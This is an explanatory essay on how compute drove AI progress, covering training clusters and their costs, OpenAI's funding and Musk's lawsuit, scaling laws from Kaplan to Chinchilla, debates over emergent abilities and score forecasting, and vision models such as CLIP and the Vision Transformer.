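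GPT-3 was too large to fit on a single chip. At two bytes per parameter, its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 chip held at most 32. Engineers therefore divide a large model among many chips. They can give each group of chips a few of the network's layers, so that text passes through the groups in turn, and they can also split the multiplications within a layer among the chips in a group. They then make many copies of the divided model and give each copy different text.

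At every training step, each copy of the model processes its share of the text and calculates a change to the parameters. The cluster must average these changes and apply the result to every copy before starting the next step, so one slow chip or overloaded cable can delay thousands of chips. A broken chip can stop the whole run, so engineers save the parameters at intervals and restart from the last saved version.

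Each copy of GPT-4 reportedly took up 120 chips, so 25,000 chips would hold about 200 copies. The chips ran well below their top speed, reportedly in part because of frequent breakdowns.

The number of useful copies also has a limit. With more copies, the cluster averages over more text at each step, but beyond some point the better average hardly improves the step. This was the obstacle OpenAI described for the years 2014 to 2016, and researchers partly overcame it by learning to train well on much larger batches.

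The chips in a training cluster have to coordinate, so the connections between them make up a substantial part of its price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the links between servers account for about 19% of the cost of buying a cluster. Because they need to coordinate, the same number of chips would be much less useful for training if they were scattered around the world.

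### From 10,000 chips to a city's worth of power

Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built a machine with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI's sole use. Few developers had trained a model on close to that many. Among the training runs for which Rahman had chip counts in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, the largest in 2016 used 800 graphics chips, at Google, and the largest in 2024 used 16,384, for Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 chips, which were slower than those used for Llama 3.1, but OpenAI never confirmed the number.

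Because newer chips are faster, Epoch AI measures capacity in *H100 equivalents* rather than total chips. This is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a machine's rated speed. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a V100 as about an eighth.

| Machine | Date | H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI | May 2020 | about 1,300, if all V100s | | |
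| Cluster that trained GPT-4 | 2022 | about 8,000 | about 18 megawatts | $800 million |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | February 2025 | 200,000 | about 300 megawatts | |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | November 2026 | 1.5 million | 946 megawatts | $35.8 billion |

The capacities of the two earlier machines were calculated from their chip counts. The power figure for GPT-4's cluster is based on 400 watts for each A100, plus 82% for the rest of the server, as in Epoch AI's estimates. The $800 million is Cottier and colleagues' estimate of the hardware's purchase price.

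Both Colossus sites belong to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) reported that xAI built the first in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the second site's capacity at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents as of August 2026. Based on its cost figure for that date, the site cost about 45 times as much as GPT-4's cluster and had about 140 times the capacity, so each dollar bought roughly three times as much computing power.

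Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any known site but not the most power. The top site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its capacity is about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average.

If all of Colossus 2 trained one model, with its chips running at the same share of their top speed as was reported for GPT-4, it could repeat GPT-4's three-month training run in about half a day. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a smaller site, Microsoft's in Atlanta, could do 23 such runs a month. Both figures are theoretical capacities. In practice, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, and large sites also serve finished models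 to customers and run many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, far fewer than the largest sites now hold.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year and their power needs every 13 months. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew faster, mostly because training runs became longer.

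### What a training run costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy. Because the chips remained useful afterwards, the team estimated the cost of the training run itself at about $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear.

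The larger sum is what a company needs before it can start, or what the hardware's owner needs if the company rents. The smaller one is closer to the cost of producing one more model on hardware the company already has. Rental prices offer a rough check. The reported run used about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million to rent at a dollar an hour.

Neither figure includes failed attempts, experiments or salaries. When Cottier and colleagues added the computing used in the rest of GPT-4's development, the hardware cost rose to $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Staff pay, including equity, made up between 29% and 49% of the full cost of the four models the team studied in detail. The number of people credited rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. The money spent on larger models therefore also paid for many more researchers and engineers, who may account for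 some of the improvement.

The same team estimated that the cost of the final training run for the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for compute, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending, and the rest from cheaper computing.

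### OpenAI's search for money

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had reason to expect large computing bills. Greg Brockman told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that the company's Dota 2 program first trained on 16 processor cores, and that the team doubled the number every week and the program became twice as good each time. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

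The story helps explain why the founders wanted a bigger computer, but it is weak evidence about AI in general. Brockman did not say how the team measured "twice as good". A program that learns by playing a game produces its own training data, so more processors brought more practice as well as more computing, whereas language models have to learn from text that people have written. Weekly doubling also soon becomes expensive, because 16 cores become more than 65,000 in twelve weeks.

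Brockman also had money at stake. His share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and he had invested in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI in December 2025. Under questioning, he conceded that the deal might have raised the value of his Cerebras investment.

In August 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company in which Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever would hold equal shares, but Musk rejected the idea. Brockman testified that Musk wanted sole control and a large stake, partly because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars (The Star, *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial*, 2026). Musk stopped making quarterly donations during the talks and left the board in February 2018.

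Altman testified that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring". Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that it raised just under $50 million in 2018, having sought $100 million. The main donors included the game developer Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business, and foundations set up by the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz. Brockman put OpenAI's computing costs for 2017 at about $30 million, so computing at that level would have used three-fifths of the money raised in 2018. In his 2018 email, Musk had given billions of dollars a year as the minimum, at least twenty times what OpenAI raised.

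OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft became its main backer. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman described 2023 as a turning point because ChatGPT's success meant OpenAI needed far more compute for research and for serving the public. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, in 2025. By the time of the trial covered in that article, OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in all.

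Computing costs rose with the funding. Brockman told the court that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is about 1,700 times the 2017 figure. Reuters reported the same two sums in *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says*, carried by The Standard, but both reports relied on Brockman's testimony. An unnamed source had also told Reuters in February that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030.

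The rise from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion in 2026 includes more than the cost of training. Much of the 2026 spending goes on answering ChatGPT users' requests, whereas OpenAI had no large product to run in 2017. The final training run of even a very large model is a small part of such a budget.

### Musk's objection and the verdict

Musk saw the same events as a betrayal. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the court, as quoted in Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer Steve Molo argued that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI had broken it by turning to profit, and that Microsoft's money had allowed Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves. On this view, OpenAI's need for computers did not justify the change, because a charity may not turn itself into a business just because it needs more money.

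OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given far less than he promised and had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he could run it. Under cross-examination, Musk conceded that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", far less than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. At the 2017 rate, $38 million would have paid for about fifteen months of computing, so OpenAI had to find money somewhere else. That doesn't refute Molo's argument, because OpenAI could have looked for larger donations or accepted that it would stay small.

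Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the for-profit company was necessary or proper.

### How Google and Anthropic paid

Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, did not need outside investors because it had a very profitable advertising business and had been designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, since the mid-2010s. It also owned the data centres that housed them.

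Google probably trained its models much more cheaply because it used its own chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run cost $30 million for Gemini Ultra and $40 million for GPT-4, although Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. A company that buys Nvidia's chips also pays for Nvidia's profit, which Google mostly avoids. The size of Google's advantage is uncertain because Google has never sold TPUs, so they have no market price. The team estimated that the 2021 TPU cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable Nvidia chip would sell for about $12,100. It valued the TPU between the two, at about $5,200.

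Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company rather than a charity. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Anthropic, which rents its computing power, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Investors paid for much of this. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research computing and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, while its revenue was $4.5 billion, according to figures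 from The Information that Epoch AI used.

All three developers paid for their largest models with commercial money, either from a parent company's profits or from investors who expected a return. None of them relied on donations for long. Musk also chose commercial funding. SpaceXAI is a business, and Anthropic is one of the customers at Colossus 2.

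## Why more compute made language models better

In pretraining, a GPT model is trained only to predict the next token of a text. Researchers can forecast how well a model will do this from the compute used to train it, but they have had much less success forecasting which tasks it will then be able to do.

### What a model learns from predicting the next token

As the formula for GPT-1 showed, training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next token. The same rule can take the form of a penalty:

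penalty for one token = −ln p

Here p is that probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. The average penalty over a large body of text is the model's *loss*, which researchers measure in units called nats.

To lower the loss, a model has to learn whatever makes text predictable. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that looks only at the last word will predict "is", while one that connects the verb with "keys" will predict "are". The text "The capital of Australia is" doesn't contain the answer, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters. To reliably predict "15" after "Anna had 12 eggs, broke 3 and bought 6 more, so she now has", a model has to do the arithmetic, because those exact words probably appear nowhere in the training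 text. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, without explicit lessons in grammar, geography or arithmetic, but on sentences like these, knowledge of those subjects lowers it most.

However, next-token prediction rewards some skills much more than others. Grammar helps predict nearly every sentence, but very few sentences end in a sum, so learning arithmetic barely lowers the average penalty. A model can also reduce its penalty on the egg sentence by guessing a smallish number, without doing the arithmetic. It should therefore learn common patterns thoroughly before it learns to reason, and its reasoning should be patchier.

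Tests of GPT-4 provide some evidence that most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training with human feedback, and the two versions did equally well on average.

### The first scaling laws

A model with more parameters can store more facts and rarer patterns. Training on more text exposes the model to each rare fact more often and makes it less likely to mistake a coincidence for a rule. Model size and the amount of text have to grow together, because a small model can't store everything useful in a large body of text, and a large model trained on too little text starts to memorise it.

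Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much each of these helps. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Three formulas fitted the results, each for the case where nothing else holds the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

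L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats per token. N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training text. C is training compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), assuming the developer divides it optimally between model size and the amount of training text.

These are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. A million-fold increase in compute, roughly the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, would halve the loss. Because the exponents are so small, developers had to plan increases in orders of magnitude.

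The arrangement of a network's parameters hardly mattered as long as their total number stayed the same. The team could change the ratio of width to depth 40-fold with little effect, and a network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

Kaplan and colleagues knew their scaling laws could not hold forever, because text is never perfectly predictable. They also expected the laws to contradict each other eventually, with the compute law predicting a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 later used more than twenty times that amount.

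Practitioners had no solid theory of why scaling laws hold, and the question is still open. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained transformers on random walks, which are sequences made by moving from point to point along the links of a network. The loss followed power laws about as closely as it does for ordinary language. Random walks contain no grammar or facts about the world, so a smoothly falling loss doesn't by itself show that a model has learned either.

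### The Chinchilla formula

According to the 2020 scaling laws, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 appeared four months later and fitted this advice, with fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. Over the next two years, several other developers built even larger models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3.

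Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that existing large language models were much too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size, so smaller models were trained on more text. At each level of compute, the loss fell as models got larger, reached a minimum and then rose again. Each time the best model size doubled, the best amount of text also doubled, with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

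The disagreement with the earlier paper came partly from the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop at that point. They also relied on smaller models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later work that also traces the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and its own checks support the 2022 advice.

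DeepMind summarised its results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss in nats per token.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, this time including all of them.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- A and α set how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and how quickly that addition shrinks as N grows.
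- B and β do the same for a limited amount of text.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3 they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(175 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

To test the formula, DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

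GPT-3's shortage of text cost it about four times as much as its limited size did. Chinchilla gave up a little on size and gained far more on text. It also used nearly twice as much compute, so the comparison flatters it. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have paid for a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.96. Better division of the same compute therefore explains about three-fifths of the improvement. (GPT-3 learned from different text, cut into different tokens, so 2.00 is really the figure for a model of its size trained on DeepMind's text.)

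Lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.94 raises the typical probability given to the right token from 13.5% to 14.4%. This small advantage multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the actual text about 400 times the probability that the other model does.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison because it used about the same training compute as Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On a set of factual questions that the models answered from memory, it scored 35.5% to Gopher's 28.2%. It did worse in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm, so the new balance between model size and amount of training text does not explain all of the improvement.

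The general advice has held up better than the formula's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The published constants had been rounded too heavily, and DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, which its researchers confirmed. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The old ones implied about 70, which conflicted with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

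| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |

With the new constants, the models rank in the same order, but Chinchilla's lead over GPT-3 is roughly half as large. The estimate of E changed by 0.13, about twice the original gap between those two models, so researchers do not know very precisely how unpredictable text is.

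Newer results suggest that the simple formula can be unreliable for forecasting loss. *Meta Models* (2026) used Delphi, a family of 88 training runs that follow one recipe. A Chinchilla-type formula, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, was off by an average of 0.149 nats on seven larger runs, more than the predicted difference in loss between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by only 0.018 nats, although the largest run used 333 times as much compute as any in the fitted set. *Skaling* (2026) found that a formula in which the effects of model size and amount of text interact, as they did in the 2020 version, extrapolated better than one that simply adds the two effects.

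### From lower loss to new abilities

These formulas predict a model's average loss over all tokens, but not which abilities it will have. The average can improve because of many small gains in phrasing or because the model has learned to do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes.

GPT-3 gave the first strong sign that a language model that predicted text better would also be more useful. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains several worked examples in *few-shot* learning (typically 10 to 100), one in *one-shot* learning, and only an instruction in *zero-shot* learning. The model's parameters stay the same in all three.

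This ability plausibly comes from next-token prediction. The web is full of glossaries, quizzes and tables, and a model that can use the pattern in the first few lines will predict the rest better. If the prompt lists ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh English word, the most likely continuation is its French translation.

Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models made better use of the examples in their prompts. Researchers at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that these gains came from scaling alone. By scaling they meant using more text as well as more parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, up from 40 for GPT-2.

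GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by repeated trials, so OpenAI tried to forecast its results from smaller models. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the finished model's loss on internal code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

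OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's programming ability, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises. The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. They were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

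This is some of the best evidence that more compute improves ability predictably, because OpenAI made its prediction in advance. But the method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so it cannot forecast skills they lack entirely. Those skills matter most to anyone wondering what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI also reported results on a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

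### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Several abilities seemed to appear unexpectedly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

On an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, even though their training compute ranged over several orders of magnitude. Accuracy jumped with the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at about 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold depends on more than compute.

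GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design, which reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, succeeded at the task despite having the same kind of design.

Wei and colleagues also found that some techniques help only above a certain amount of training compute. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to mathematical word problems only above about 10²³ FLOP. This may help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that having models write out their steps lowered accuracy on MATH, while Minerva relied on written steps a year later.

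Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and that the answer has five digits. If the digits are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p⁵:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
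|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

As models grow, p, the chance of getting each part of an answer right, can rise gradually while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look more sudden, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

The team checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong characters in each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact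 match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

The argument that strict scoring creates the sudden jumps works well for arithmetic. It also agrees with an earlier observation by Wei and colleagues that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models while their scores stayed near chance. But the jumps still matter, because the strict score is often the one that counts. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. Finding a smoother measure afterwards also does not help a developer predict when the strict score will jump.

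The way tests are scored may not explain every jump in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on sums of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. The starting point seems to have decided whether a model learned the general method. Small models trained on an artificial task are weak evidence about systems like GPT-4, but they show that a real split can exist.

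*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified another problem with multiple-choice tests. To score a point, a model must give the right option more probability than every wrong one. Forecasters therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, and the loss on the right answer gives little information about those.

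### Predicting test scores from compute

Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace the argument over jumps with measurements of how well test scores can be predicted. The first large result came from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalyzed published data and found that scores followed a simple trend in pretraining loss only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

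Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by skipping loss and predicting scores directly from compute. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted this formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On larger models that the team had held back, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

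The two findings are compatible. The Apple team controlled the training recipe and ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat stretch before a jump in scores. Their largest model used 6.7 times as much compute as the largest in the fitted set, far less than the million-fold growth in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

Some researchers doubt that a single formula can describe how scale affects every test score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some scores rise steadily with scale while others level off or fall. It describes a neural network trained to predict a language model's accuracy from its earlier results. The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

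The newest method, described in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), makes tests easier by degrees so that even weak models score above zero. One way is to show the model a worked solution with some of the words masked. Without hints, Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as more hints were given, and extra hints acted much like extra compute. The team could therefore fit one surface relating accuracy to both hints and compute, and use it to predict how a large model would score without hints.

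The researchers made their best forecast with a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points. The larger model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

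This method is an advance on 2022 because it finds a trend in the results of models that look incapable. It has not yet passed the test OpenAI set itself with GPT-4, because the larger models already existed and the team chose the shape of its curve after studying them. The method also needs worked solutions, which do not exist for tasks that nobody has solved.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change test scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. No law based on pretraining alone can account for this change, so the paper estimates the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average.

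### "The Bitter Lesson"

The argument that more compute improves AI predates GPT-3 and applies beyond language models. In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that many AI researchers still cite. Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The general methods he meant were search and learning. In chess, for example, researchers had spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions.

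The explanation was that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be the obvious way to improve a system, and it does help for a while. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. The lesson is bitter because researchers worked hard to add knowledge that ends up mattering little.

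The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the system. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked well because people had designed them to detect an object wherever it appears in the picture.

Evidence from language models partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. Sutton would have expected the finding that a transformer's shape hardly matters. But Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The two predicted equally well near the start of a passage, and the LSTMs fell behind further in, where there was more earlier text to use. So more compute helped most in a design that people had invented to make use of it. Similarly, DeepMind ran careful experiments that let it get a better model, Chinchilla, from the same compute.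 But neither example involved teaching a model the rules of English, which is the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warned against, so Brooks's objection limits Sutton's lesson without overturning it.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that search and learning have historically outperformed other methods on some problems, but asks which other problems resemble those and what to do about the ones that don't.

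Sutton's explanation, that compute keeps getting cheaper, also fits the years after 2018 less well than his conclusion does, because developers got most of their extra compute by spending more.

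## Why vision systems improved

More compute also improved vision systems, but in different ways. Networks that recognise objects improved when developers trained them on hundreds of millions of web images that nobody had labelled by hand. Image generators could make full use of large computers only after researchers found a more stable training method. Systems that answer questions about pictures got much of their ability from language models, so they also benefited from the compute used to train those models.

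### Learning to recognise images from captions

The standard ImageNet training set contains about 1.3 million hand-labelled pictures. Hand labelling is slow, and a network trained on this set learns to recognize only 1,000 categories. The 2018 classifier that learned from Instagram hashtags needed no hand labelling in pretraining, but it could still assign only labels from a fixed list.

OpenAI removed the list with CLIP, which it introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The company gathered 400 million images from the web, along with the text that accompanied them, and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. At each step CLIP compares 32,768 images with 32,768 captions, and training pushes the numbers for each image towards those for its own caption and away from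 the rest. The probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image i is:

P = exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly the probability is concentrated on the closest match. The penalty is −ln P, as in next-token prediction. A second penalty is calculated the same way for matching captions to images.

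To sort pictures into categories, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a school bus", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches each picture. CLIP named the right ImageNet category for 76.2% of pictures without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. This matched ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015 that had trained on all of them.

The best version of CLIP took about 12 days to train on 256 V100 chips. At 60 trillion operations a second per chip, that is about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly twice the compute of the hashtag classifier and a twentieth of GPT-3's. CLIP's new ability to recognise whatever a user could describe therefore owed more to the captions and the matching task than to more compute. The matching task also saved compute. OpenAI had first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. Predicting only which words appeared was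 three times as efficient, and matching whole captions to images was four times as efficient again.

More compute improved CLIP even after OpenAI had settled on the method. Across five versions spanning a 44-fold range of compute, the average error on 36 datasets fell smoothly as compute increased, although results on individual datasets were erratic.

CLIP also handled unfamiliar pictures better, a task Marcus had named as a basic weakness of deep learning. On ObjectNet, a test set that shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3%, while a conventional network with the same ImageNet score got about 33%. But CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple program trained on the raw pixels, because CLIP's training data contained almost no similar pictures. The varied web images it was trained on therefore probably covered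 many more kinds of pictures, but didn't give CLIP a general way to handle kinds they didn't cover.

### Pictures as sequences of patches

CLIP's best image network was a Vision Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published four months earlier. Until then, the leading image networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters at every position in a picture. Brooks had pointed to this built-in human design in his reply to Sutton.

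Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues left out nearly all of that design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut a picture into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network multiplies the 768 colour values in each patch by a trained matrix and adds numbers that represent the patch's position. At the start of training, these position numbers don't indicate which patches are neighbours, so the network had to learn the layout of a picture from examples. It learned to give nearby patches similar position numbers.

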